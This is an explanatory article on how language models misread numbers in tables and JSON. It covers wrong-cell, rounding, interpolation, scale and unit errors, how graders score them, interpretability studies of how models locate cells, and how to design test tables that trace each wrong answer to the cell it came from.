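# Numerical and unit errors when language models answer questions from tables and JSON

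## What a model must get right to report a number from a table

Table question answering means answering questions in ordinary language from data in rows and columns, such as company accounts, health records or scientific results. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of language models for this task. It divides the questions into retrieval questions, which need only the right cells, and reasoning questions, which need further inference. The answer to either kind is often a number, and a wrong number can look right. The model may return the figure from the next row, round the correct one, fill a gap with a guess, lose the unit, or misjudge which of two quantities is larger.

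### The table as text

Before a text-only model can use a table, someone has to write the table out as a line of text. This step is serialisation. Common formats are CSV (values separated by commas), Markdown (columns marked off by vertical bars), HTML and JSON, which pairs each value with the name of its field. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MoMaTune*, use a very bare version for numerical records, a string of pairs such as "fat: 3.4". Here is a small invented table in JSON, with figures for two factories:

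```json
{
  "metadata": {"revenue": "thousand EUR"},
  "rows": [
    {"plant": "Arden", "period": "2025Q3", "revenue": 48317.6, "energy": "1.92 GWh"},
    {"plant": "Arden", "period": "2025Q4", "revenue": null},
    {"plant": "Arden", "period": "2026Q1", "revenue": 50117.6},
    {"plant": "Boyle", "period": "2025Q3", "revenue": 48371.2, "energy": "1875 MWh"}
  ]
}
```

"Null" means the record holds no value, which is different from zero. The currency and its multiplier appear only once, at the top, away from the revenue figures. The energy figures are listed with their own units, and the two units differ.

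A tokeniser, a fixed program that runs before the model, cuts this text into tokens, which are short strings from a set vocabulary. According to Lyu and colleagues, the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma-4 models give every digit its own token, while GPT-4o, Llama-3 and phi-4 merge digits into groups of up to three. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that larger groups make the text shorter and the model faster but require a large vocabulary of number tokens. According to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, Llama 3.1 8B forms its groups from the left. Arden's 48317 then becomes 483 and 17, and Boyle's 48371 becomes 483 and 71, so the whole-number parts of the two revenues differ in only one token. Writing Arden's number as 48,317 changes the groups to 48 and 317. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*,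 found that adding commas made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much better at arithmetic, but those models are now old, and arithmetic is a different task from copying numbers.

The usual training loss treats these tokens as labels. It penalises the model for giving the correct next token a low probability, but doesn't account for how much each digit is worth. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with 0.4271. Raising the first decimal digit by one changes the value by 23.4%, while raising the fourth changes it by 0.0234%, yet each edit replaces one token. They then made similar edits to records from a particle-physics dataset and measured how far each model's internal representation of the record moved. Across seven pretrained models, the first-digit edit moved the representation only 1.12 to 2.14 times as far as the fourth-digit edit, although its numerical effect was a thousand times larger. Results for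 the two ways of splitting numbers overlapped. The experiment gives reason to expect trouble with near-identical numbers, but it measured representations rather than wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often that trouble occurs. The models were also fairly small.

### From question to answer

To report Arden's revenue in 2025Q3, a model must match "Arden" and "2025Q3" to one row and "revenue" to one field. Models appear to do this partly by counting the separators between cells. Returning the value in that cell, with no calculation, is a cell lookup. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term data referencing error for any response that miscites table content or omits content it needed, including in its reasoning. In one of their examples, the model had to name an award but gave the entry from the adjacent "Organization" column. They attribute these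 errors mainly to tables being dense and full of similar rows and columns. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia tables, 14% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained at least one data referencing error. Of those responses, 47% still ended in the correct answer, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the model read the table correctly. A larger model detected the errors, with about 93% accuracy on manual inspection.

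After finding the cell, the model must copy its digits. Many models make mistakes when copying long lists of numbers. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy decimals of about 28 digits into Python code. With 100 numbers, 44% of runs in one batch and 39% in another were perfect. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that the newer and stronger models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also often failed to reproduce lists of 200 to 500 simulated measurements exactly.

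We can't infer much from either result about copying one short value. A model that copies each item correctly with probability 0.99 gets a single item right 99% of the time, but a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time. Haque and colleagues found that accuracy on long lists is even lower than this, because accuracy per item also falls. Wen and colleagues' explanation may carry over to tables. They argue that models copy partly by finding a stretch of text that resembles the current one and continuing from there, so repeated patterns make them continue from the wrong place. The Arden and Boyle rows for 2025Q3 resemble each other in this way, although Wen and colleagues did not test table lookups.

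An answer needs the right unit and scale as well as the right digits. NIST's *Guide to the SI*, from the US standards institute, defines the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit. The unit is what the number counts or measures, here euros. The scale is the multiplier attached to the unit, here thousand. XBRL International, which maintains a standard for machine-readable company reports, separates the two for money. When a report shows GBP 10 million, the preparer tags the printed figure with scale="6", and software expands it to 10000000 while the unit remains GBP. For energy, the same standard provides units such as the megajoule and gigajoule, whose prefixes carry the multiplier. The example table uses both arrangements, so a model has to get "thousand EUR" from the metadata for revenue and notice the prefixes G and M for energy.

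Some questions also require a conversion or a calculation. Arden's revenue in euros is 48,317.6 × 1,000 = 48,317,600. Its growth from 2025Q3 to 2026Q1 is (50,117.6 − 48,317.6) / 48,317.6, or 3.7%. A model should round only after dividing, because rounding both revenues to the nearest million euros first gives 2,000 / 48,000, or 4.2%. It must also convert values to a common unit before comparing them. Arden used 1.92 GWh of energy, or 1,920 MWh, which is more than Boyle's 1,875 MWh.

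Finally, the model has to write the result at the precision the question asks for. "48,300 thousand EUR" is correct if the user wants Arden's revenue to the nearest hundred thousand euros, but not if the user wants the recorded figure. The reader may be unable to tell whether the figure has been rounded, because trailing zeros are ambiguous. NIST gives the example of 1200 m, in which the last two zeros could be measured digits or placeholders, whereas 1.200 km implies that they are measured.

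Each of these steps can fail while the others succeed:

| Question | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's revenue, 2025Q3 | 48,371.2 thousand EUR | 48,317.6 thousand EUR | Wrong-cell error: the value is in the table but belongs to Boyle |
| Arden's revenue, 2025Q3, as recorded | 48,300 thousand EUR | 48,317.6 thousand EUR | Rounding that nobody asked for |
| Arden's revenue, 2025Q4 | 49,217.6 thousand EUR | No value recorded | Interpolated value: the midpoint of the quarters on either side |
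| Arden's revenue, 2025Q3 | 48,317.6 euros | 48,317.6 thousand EUR | Scale error: too small by a factor of 1,000 |
| Larger energy user, 2025Q3 | Boyle | Arden | Comparison error: 1,875 is greater than 1.92 only if the units are ignored |

An answer of "48,317.6" without a unit is incomplete. It should be grouped with the scale error because a reader who assumes the unit is euros will be off by a factor of 1,000.

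It can also be hard to identify the kind of error from the answer alone. If the correct cell is Arden's 48317.6 and the model answers "48,371.6", it may have swapped two digits or mixed that cell with Boyle's 48371.2.

### How far off an answer is

A grader scores an answer by comparing it with an answer key, which contains the reference answer, its unit, the required precision and the range of values that count as correct.

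Relative error is the absolute difference between answer and key, divided by the absolute value of the key. For Boyle's revenue given as Arden's:

|48,371.2 − 48,317.6| / 48,317.6 = 53.6 / 48,317.6 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%.

Tolerance is the largest error at which the grader still accepts an answer. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, a set of financial calculation problems, allow 0.2%, which here would mean:

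0.002 × 48,317.6 ≈ 96.6, so the grader accepts anything from 48,221.0 to 48,414.2.

Exact match accepts only the key itself, after a stated clean-up of formatting such as removing commas:

"48,317.6" → 48317.6 = 48317.6, accepted; "48,300" → 48300 ≠ 48317.6, rejected.

Boyle's figure falls inside the 0.2% range, so a tolerance that is strict by the field's standards would count a wrong-cell error as correct. Lyu and colleagues use a 10% tolerance when they ask a model to infer a missing value from the rest of a record. That suits an estimate, but for a lookup of Arden's 2025Q3 revenue it would accept every revenue figure in the example table. Exact match avoids this problem, but its results depend heavily on how answers are cleaned up. Zhou and colleagues point out that it can reject "01-01" where the key has "Jan 1", and that scores cannot be fairly compared between systems that clean up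 answers by different rules.

Relative error also misses some failures. If the key is 48,317.6 thousand euros and the model answers "48,317.6 euros", a grader that compares only the numbers finds an error of zero. With both amounts in euros, the error is |48,317.6 − 48,317,600| / 48,317,600, or 99.9%. Tang and colleagues note that scoring for FinanceMath, an earlier set of problems, ignores units and signs. The missing quarter has no key to divide by, so a grader needs another way to recognise "no value recorded" as the correct answer.

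### Reading errors and formula errors

A model can read every cell correctly and still choose the wrong calculation. Asked for Arden's growth from 2025Q3 to 2026Q1, it might divide the increase of 1,800 by the later revenue instead of the earlier one and answer 3.6% instead of 3.7%. The inputs and arithmetic are correct, but the model lacks the definition of growth, so presenting the table more clearly would not help.

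Tang and colleagues sorted 80 failures of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by type. Their counts add up to 32 calculation errors, 21 wrong formulas, 20 misunderstandings of the problem and 7 cases in which the model extracted the wrong value. In *TaTToo*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had experts classify 500 wrong answers from a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about tables. They found that 47.7% of the errors arose while the model was locating the relevant rows and columns, and another 34.3% while it was working with the contents it had retrieved. The two results do not really conflict, because the financial problems in Tang and colleagues' study require several formulas in a row and half of the sampled failures came from the hardest set, while the smaller model's questions depend more on the table itself. Zou and colleagues also looked only at answers that an automatic checker had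 picked as the best of 32 attempts, so their sample leans towards mistakes that such a checker misses. The share of reading errors evidently depends on the questions, and neither study's figure would carry over to a set of plain lookups.

Studies also label these errors differently. Tang and colleagues count problems with unit conversions, percentage formats and signs as calculation errors, so their 32 cases include some that would be scale errors in the table above. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) uses narrower categories for models that answer by writing code. In a selection error, the code did not find the expected numbers in the table. In a calculation error, it found them but computed the wrong result. In a scale or sign error, only the multiplier or the sign was wrong. Syntax errors and crashes have their own categories. This scheme works because the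 evaluator has a record of which cells the correct answer uses. The final number alone may not show whether the model used a wrong formula or a wrong cell.

### Why a plausible number escapes notice

A wrong number of the right size can go unnoticed, whereas a refusal makes it clear that something is missing, and a malformed answer, such as broken JSON, usually stops the program that tries to read it. Haque and colleagues make the same point about generated code, which can contain an altered constant and still run without raising an exception. Numbers also have little redundancy. Readers can recognise a misspelt word and correct it from the surrounding letters, but they can't tell from the digits of 48,371.2 that the figure belongs to another factory.

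*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software that turns document pages into text, sets a higher minimum penalty for errors that can mislead a reader than for visible gaps. A misleading error, such as a wrong value in a form, lowers the score by at least ten points out of 100. A visible gap, such as a missing value whose caption is still there, lowers it by at least five. Doulcet and colleagues say that this ranking is expert judgement, not a measurement, and an application that cannot tolerate gaps might reverse it. They also observe that scores based on overall similarity barely change when one digit on a long page is wrong, so an automatic check can miss the error as easily as a person can.

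The answer for the missing quarter, 49,217.6, gives a reader little sign that it is wrong. It has one decimal place like its neighbours, lies between them and fits a steady rise. A check for impossible values or sudden jumps would not catch it, so the user would have to go back to the table and find the null.

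## Testing whether the model reads the right cell

An evaluator knows in advance which cell holds the answer, unlike a user looking at a plausible figure such as 49,217.6. The evaluator can therefore test a model with a plain cell lookup. Because a lookup involves no formula, a wrong value means the model failed to find the cell or to copy it. Some researchers have studied the internals of small models to see how they find a cell, while others have asked models for thousands of cells and classified the wrong answers.

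### How a model finds a cell

In *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced how five open models from the Qwen and Llama families look up table cells. They generated 500 Markdown tables with 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns, and filled them with random words so that the models could not answer from memory. One question asked for the "element" belonging to the "director". Most of the results concern Qwen3-4B, which answered 90% of the questions correctly.

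A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer it has an internal state for every token, which is a long list of numbers, and small units called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find out which states matter for a lookup. In the factory table from the previous section, for example, a researcher could run the model on the question about Arden's revenue and save the internal states. They then ask for Arden's energy instead, but replace one state with the saved one. If the model now answers with the revenue, the replaced state contained the information about which column to read.

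The size of the effect depends on M, the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the other answer:

effect = (M after patching − M for the altered question) / (M for the original question − M for the altered question)

If M is 6 for the original question, −4 for the altered one and 5 after patching, the effect is 9/10, or 0.9. An effect near 1 means the patch almost fully restored the original answer, and an effect near 0 means it made almost no difference.

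In Qwen3-4B, the states that mattered changed with depth:

| Layers | Where patching changes the answer | What Zhang and colleagues think happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | The row and column names in the question | The model matches the question to the table's headers |
| 17–23 | The target cell | The model locates the cell by its coordinates |
| 24 onwards | Almost nowhere in the table or question | The value has moved to the last token, where the answer begins |

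To study the middle stage, they trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a row or column number from a token's internal state. R² is the share of variation in the true positions that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. At layer 17 the probes reached an R² of 0.954 for columns and 0.809 for rows. The predicted column number rose from cell to cell and fell back to zero at the start of each new row. It became less accurate as tables grew.

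The position information appeared first at the vertical bars between cells and later at the cells, which suggests that the model counts bars. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting extra bars into the target row. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 26.2% when the bars came before the target column, but only to 68.8% when they came after it. Random characters of the same length, placed before the target, left accuracy at 66.5%, so the model was counting bars rather than measuring distance in the text.

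A stray separator in a cell of test data could shift every later column in that row. For example, an unquoted 48,317.6 in a CSV file contains a comma that would act as a separator. Zhang and colleagues ran the insertion test only on Markdown, though their probes also recovered positions from CSV and HTML. They did not examine JSON, where the field name appears beside each value, so the model may not need to count.

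Rows seem to work differently. Zhang and colleagues identified the 20 attention heads that most strongly link the row name in the question to the matching label in the table, and set their output to zero. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 5.2% (an appendix gives 5.8%). Removing any part of a model can cause general damage, but removing 20 random heads lowered accuracy by only 13.8 percentage points, and removing the 20 equivalent heads for columns lowered it by only 6.6. However, without the row heads, only 29.4% of answers came from the right column in the wrong row, so most of the failures were not simple mix-ups of rows.

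Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model finds the row by matching its label, and the column mainly by its position. But each column in their tables held words from its own category, such as gemstones under "gemstone", so the model could also have recognised the right column by meaning. Meaning would help much less in a table of numbers.

The details also vary between models. In Qwen2.5-32B, the locating stage ran from layer 27 to layer 46. In the two Llama models, patching the table's tokens had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in these models the last token fetches the value directly from the table.

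A probe can show that a quantity is readable from a model's internal state, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line so that it can break lines at the right width. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model stored it along a twisting curve in about six dimensions, so a high R² doesn't show how a model stores a quantity either. Zhang and colleagues used an intervention to study how a model selects columns. Adding a "shift" to the internal state of a column header moved the model's choice of cell sideways, with an effect of 1.079 for four columns to the right but only 0.197 for one.

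### What attention can show

Attention weights record how much each head draws on each earlier token. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured them in 16 open models, using 2,000 questions from four table datasets. In the early layers attention spread across the whole table. In the middle layers it narrowed to a few cells related to the question, and in the later layers it widened slightly while the table's contribution to the output grew. This resembles the sequence Zhang and colleagues found by patching, though the layers do not match exactly.

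To test whether the pattern matters, Wang, Qin and colleagues blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points in all five models. Blocking the last quarter lowered it by only 6.5 points for TAMA, a Llama model tuned for tables, but the Qwen models' accuracy fell sharply whichever quarter was blocked. The test shows that models need access to the table in the layers where accuracy fell sharply. Because it hides every cell at once, it can't show that attention to the correct cell produces the correct answer.

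A smaller check comes closer to that question. For each of 200 lookup questions, Wang, Qin and colleagues listed the 20 cells with the most attention in layers 10 to 15. When the correct cell was on the list, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. The correct cell was missing from the list for 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's. So for nearly half of Llama's wrong answers, the correct cell was among the 20 with the most attention. The list is generous, though, since 20 cells would cover the whole of a small table.

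*From Table to Cell* (2026) compares models' attention with human-checked labels showing which cells in 1,600 tables were relevant to the question. Attention matched the labels poorly in ordinary models, which process text from left to right, and better in models trained to use context from both directions. An attention map may help to explain a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence that a model read a particular cell. The returned value is usually more informative for an evaluator, and it is available for closed models too.

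### Lookup by header and lookup by position

*NEEDLEINATABLE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models return the right cell value. It uses 750 tables, most of them from Wikipedia, statistical reports and airline accounts, and turns a random 60% of the cells in each into questions. Of the resulting 287,000 questions, about 142,000 identify the cell by its headers, such as the result on a given date, and the other 145,000 identify it by position, such as the value in the third row and fourth column.

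| Model | Lookup by header | Lookup by position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 26.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.7% | 35.4% |
| TableGPT2 | 73.9% | 8.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% | 9.5% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that models find cells by matching words in the question to words in the table, and have a poor grasp of the grid itself. This can be reconciled with the evidence that models count separators. In Zhang and colleagues' account, a model lines up the cell's position with that of the named header, which it can do without turning the words "fourth column" into a position.

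The scores on header questions are hard to interpret. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o answered correctly over several attempts. Yet it later scored 68.3% on a sample of them. Inconsistent reading and mismatches in the form of the answer could each explain some of the gap, but the published scores don't separate the two.

Questions about cell position can also produce errors unrelated to reading. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on images of 629 tables. When the prompt stated that numbering starts at zero and that the header doesn't count as a row, scores for identifying the first cell rose by 83.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 94.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Without those details, the models had evidently used a different convention from the answer key.

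Even with the convention stated, both models did badly on rows. GPT-5.2 scored 94% to 96% when asked for a column by number but at most 5.1% for a row. The comparison is not quite fair, because the row questions had multi-part answers and every part had to match. On one set of questions about cell coordinates, GPT-5.2 scored about 3% by exact match and 42 points higher with partial credit. A model that got every column right but miscounted every row by one would produce much the same result. Ahsan and colleagues found that scores generally improved when the models received the table as text, but rows and coordinates remained the weak point.

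Merged cells make the convention even less clear. On tables with multi-level headers, DeepSeek-R1 answered 72.4% of position questions correctly in Markdown but only 9.6% in HTML, where every other model in the comparison scored below 7%. Thirteen of the 14 models scored lower in HTML than in Markdown, so the answer key may count merged cells differently from the models. Most users ask for "Arden" and "2025Q3" rather than row 1, so lookup by header should be the main test and lookup by position a diagnostic.

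### Tracing a wrong answer to its cell

*Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) uses tables designed to show whether wrong answers come from neighbouring rows, neighbouring columns or outside the table, which an accuracy score alone cannot show. Each table has 256 cells and no repeated values, so any value the model returns from the table can be traced to one cell. The questions give a value in one column and ask for the value in another column of the same row.

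One experiment compared two ways of writing out the same table. The row-by-row version listed the headers once at the top, and the column-by-column version put each header next to its own values. The experiment tested three small models, two from the Qwen family and Phi-3.5 Mini, on 300 tables of each shape. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, the row-by-row version led by 42 to 54 points. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, the column-by-column version led by 35 to 59 points.

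The wrong answers show why. When Qwen Coder read a table of 4 rows and 64 columns written row by row, 69% of its answers came from the right row but only 4% from the right column. Picking cells at random would give 25% and 1.6%. When the researchers wrote a table of 64 rows column by column, the pattern reversed, with 77% of answers from the right column and 7% from the right row. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model preserves whichever relation the text places close together and loses the one it has to reconstruct by counting. Finding a cell 50 columns along a row, for example, requires a long count. The researchers did not look inside the models, but the result fits the evidence on separators.

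*ViTaB-A* (2026), a benchmark in which models must cite the cells that support an answer, found a similar imbalance in Markdown and image tables, where models cited the correct row about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the correct column. JSON was the exception. This fits the explanation that models have trouble connecting a value to a distant header, because JSON repeats the field name in every record.

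These results are compatible with the *TABVERSE* results because the two sets of questions identify rows differently. Models have trouble finding a row when the question gives its number. When the question names something in the row, they are more likely to get the column wrong than the row. A test should therefore record the row and column of each wrong answer and describe how its questions identify the row.

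### Misreadings inside the reasoning

Tracing the final answer misses values that the model misread in earlier steps. The study of data referencing errors by Yang and colleagues includes these misreadings, and divides the errors into incorrect citations, such as the award taken from the "Organization" column, and omissions. In one omission, a model listing the festivals held in October skipped the row for 23 October.

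In another example, Qwen3-8B had to count first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed 19 rows, flagged a possible problem, and went through the list again with different numbering, but it left out the same row each time. It answered 16 instead of 17. The missing row had the same date, event and placing as the one above it, but a different rider.

To find such errors in thousands of responses, Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge. They split long responses into segments and gave the judge the table, the question and the true answer. Without the true answer, the judge could accept a misreading. In one case, a response credited the Soviet Union with 7 silver medals, a figure from the gold column, and the judge caught the mistake only when given the true answer. They told the judge to ignore errors of reasoning and calculation. Three annotators checked 100 of its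 judgements and agreed with 92.67% of them on average.

The study reports three ratios. On WikiTableQuestions, the set of questions about Wikipedia tables mentioned earlier, Qwen3-8B answered 4,344 questions. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

- Error rate: responses with at least one referencing error, divided by all responses. 610 / 4,344 = 14.04%.
- Correct despite an error: responses with an error but a correct final answer, divided by all responses with an error. 286 / 610 = 46.89%.
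- Errors among wrong answers: wrong answers whose response contains an error, divided by all wrong answers. 324 / 993 = 32.63%.

The same counts imply that about 82% of responses without a referencing error were correct, against 47% of those with one. Referencing errors don't cause all of that difference, because a difficult table can lead to both misreadings and other mistakes. Yang and colleagues likewise warn against treating the third ratio as the share of wrong answers caused by misreading.

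Results on WikiTableQuestions differed widely between models:

| Model | Accuracy | Responses with a referencing error | Of these, final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4% | 5.7% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 14.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 16.2% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.3% | 17.6% | 23.9% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8% | 35.5% | 33.0% |
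| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 26.9% |
| Llama4-Scout | 55.7% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how reliably it reads a table. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B are almost equally accurate, but gpt-oss-20b made referencing errors less than half as often. Extra training on tables raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 43% to 76%, but the resulting model, Table-R1-Zero-7B, made referencing errors slightly more often.

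Such comparisons depend partly on how many values each model quotes, because the error rate is the share of responses that contain an error. If a model misquotes 0.5% of values, a response that quotes 40 of them has an 18% chance of containing an error. The judge's mistakes also affect the comparisons, especially at the lowest rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 7% of clean responses, a model that never misread anything would get an error rate of 7%, which is higher than the rate reported for gpt-oss-20b. The judge must therefore wrongly flag less than 7% of clean responses, but its overall accuracy of 92.67% doesn't show how much less.

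Qwen3-8B's error rate varied widely by task. It was 10.55% on TableBench, a mixed set of table questions, and 14.06% on SciTab, where the model judges claims about scientific tables. It was 18.45% on ToTTo, where the model describes a table in words, and 33.57% on FinQA, which asks for calculations from company reports. Table format made less difference, with error rates on WikiTableQuestions of 14.04% for JSON, 14.34% for Markdown and 17.54% for CSV.

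### Why a misreading can end in a correct answer

Many of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses still reached the right answer, mainly because an answer often depends on only part of what the response quotes. Suppose the question is whether Arden's revenue in 2026Q1 was higher than Boyle's in 2025Q3. A model that takes Boyle's figure from Arden's row will compare 50,117.6 with 48,317.6 instead of 48,371.2, and correctly answer yes.

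Yang and colleagues give a real example of this from SciTab. Qwen3-8B was checking a claim that certain methods had the best scores for every language pair. For Turkish to English, it gave a rival method's score as 0.704 instead of 0.714. The error didn't change the conclusion, because the winning score was 0.763. In the table, 0.704 is the rival's score in the next column, for Chinese to English. The response also gave another method's Chinese to English score, 0.744, in place of its Turkish to English score, 0.762. The model more likely read the wrong cells than miscopied a digit.

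The kind of answer also affects how often a faulty response reaches the correct answer. On SciTab, where answers are true or false, 65.6% of faulty responses did so, compared with 13.4% on TableBench. A model may also correct a misreading later in its reasoning, and the judge must have wrongly flagged some correct responses. Misreadings that don't change the final answer may be acceptable in an application that shows users only that answer, but not if users also rely on the figures in the explanation.

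### Prompts, critics and second attempts

Instructing Qwen3-8B to use only the table and not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything helped only a little. In tests by Yang and colleagues, its error rate on WikiTableQuestions fell from 14.04% to 12.50%, and its accuracy rose from 77.14% to 77.51%.

Using a second model as a critic worked better. In critic filtering, the model answers each question eight times and the critic keeps the responses with the fewest referencing errors. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 77.6% to 79.7% across all WikiTableQuestions, and from 64.6% to 70.4% on questions where only some of the eight responses contained an error. On the same questions, a simple majority vote over all eight answers did about as well, at 70.8%, and a vote among the filtered responses reached 73.5%.

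Resampling happens earlier, while the model is still reasoning. The critic checks each segment, and the model rewrites a rejected segment up to eight times before continuing. Accuracy on WikiTableQuestions rose from 77.1% to 78.9% for Qwen3-8B. The largest gain was for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, from 54.8% to 66.7%. The models were unchanged, so they must have been able to read many of the misread cells correctly on another attempt.

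The critic in these experiments was the same judge that had access to the true answers, which no deployed system would have, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter critic that works without the true answers. Training raised its F1 score, which combines how many errors it finds with how often the errors it flags are real, from 69.5% to 78.2%. With this critic, resampling reduced Qwen3-8B's error rate on WikiTableQuestions from 14.0% to 10.1% and raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

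Fewer misreadings do not always mean more correct answers. Qwen3-8B made referencing errors in a third of its FinQA responses, but resampling with the stronger critic improved its accuracy by only 0.4 points. More than half of the responses with referencing errors already reached the correct answer, and FinQA also requires the model to choose a formula, which a critic of table reading does not check.

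### Larger and newer models

Yang and colleagues tested open models they describe as having 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. One of these, Llama4-Scout, has more parameters in total but uses about 17 billion at a time, and they ran a compressed version of it, which may have added errors. The studies of internal mechanisms also used small open models, because patching and ablation require access to the model's internal states. The error rates from these studies should not be applied to the strongest current systems.

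The evidence on larger models is indirect. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, still missed about one in five header lookups in *NEEDLEINATABLE*, though the uncertainty described above applies to those questions. In *TABVERSE*, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 57% to 58% of 700 ordinary table questions when given the tables as text, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 65% to 66%. These figures are a poor measure of misreading. The researchers chose half of the questions because the two models had together answered them correctly at most three times in six attempts, and exact-match scoring also penalises differences in wording. Newer models have since replaced both. Anyone who wants the misreading rate of a current model on a particular kind of table will probably have to measure it.

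### Building a probe

A useful probe makes it easy to confuse cells and easy to tell which cell the model confused. Here is a small invented example:

| Site | Period | Revenue | Revenue, net | Revenue, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 2025Q3 | 481376 | 290514 | 637208 |
| Arden | 2025Q4 | 714935 | 568127 | 902643 |
| Arden North | 2025Q3 | 359082 | 846751 | 175469 |

The rows are near-duplicates: each of the other two differs from the first only in its period or its site. The headers share a word. All the values have six digits, so neither length nor size gives away the column, and no value occurs twice. If the question asks for Arden's net revenue in 2025Q3, the key is 290514, and each wrong answer has a likely explanation:

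| Answer | Likely error |
|---|---|
| 481376 | Right row, wrong column |
| 568127 | Right column, wrong period |
| 846751 | Right column, wrong site |
| 902643 | Wrong row and wrong column |
| 290541 | Right cell, last two digits swapped in copying |
| "Revenue, net" | The header instead of the value |
| 523860 | Value found nowhere in the table, which needs the tests in the next section |

Zhang and colleagues sort answers in much the same way, into correct answers and six kinds of error, but would class 290541 as a value that is not in the table. The copying error is recognisable here because no two values share a digit in the same position. Tables with more than ten values can't meet that condition, as there are only ten digits. An evaluator can still trace a single altered digit if every two values differ in at least three positions, or a swapped pair if they differ in at least five.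 Tables with nearly identical values are also worth testing, but separately, since their errors are harder to trace.

Yang and colleagues believe that similar rows and columns are a main cause of referencing errors. To test this, the evaluator can build each table twice, once with similar labels and once with clearly different ones, such as Arden, Boyle and Corley for the sites. Every value stays in place, so any difference in accuracy comes from the labels.

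The questions should cover cells throughout the table, because accuracy can depend on the table's length and on where the answer is. The evaluator should also compare the pattern of errors with chance. In a table with 20 rows and 10 columns, each question has 199 wrong cells, of which 19 are in the right column and 9 are in the right row. Wrong cells picked at random would therefore be in the right column 9.5% of the time and in the right row 4.5% of the time. If either share is much higher among the model's errors, the model is finding one coordinate but not the other.

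Ma and colleagues extracted the answer by taking the first six-digit number in the response that also occurred in the table. This works for short answers, but with a reasoning model it could pick up a number from an intermediate step, and it would skip an invented value. Asking for the final answer in a fixed field and saving the full response is safer. Because every value in the table is unique, a program can then match each number in the reasoning to its cell, and a person or judge model only has to check whether the response described each number correctly.

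Strong models may make few errors on a table this small, so measuring their error rate takes many questions. If a model answers n independent questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model with a perfect score on 300 questions could therefore still read the wrong cell about once in every 100 lookups.

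## Testing for rounded, interpolated and invented values

If an answer such as 523860 appears nowhere in the table, the model didn't just copy the wrong cell. It may have rounded the correct value, estimated it from neighbouring values, or invented it. Rounding suggests that the model found the right cell, but the evaluator can't assume this if the model estimated or invented the value.

Suppose a table records meter readings of 10.2 for January, 17.9 for February and 11.0 for March:

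| Request | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February's reading to the nearest whole number | 18 | Requested rounding, so the answer is correct |
| February's reading | 18 | Unrequested rounding |
| Percentage rise from January to February | 80% | Early rounding: the model calculated with 10 and 18, but the recorded values give 75.5% |
| February's reading | 10.6 | Interpolated value: the midpoint between January and March |
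| February's reading | 13.7 | Invented value: neither the table nor a simple estimate explains it |

### Rounding that nobody asked for

One question in Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* asked for the adjusted 2022 earnings of YDUQS, a Brazilian education company, in millions of reais. The correct answer in the key is 1,458.7, and the chatbot Grok 4 answered 1,459. The rounding may have come from a source, because Grok had to find the figure on the web and cited sources that it said gave 1,459 million. An evaluator can rule out this possibility by supplying the table.

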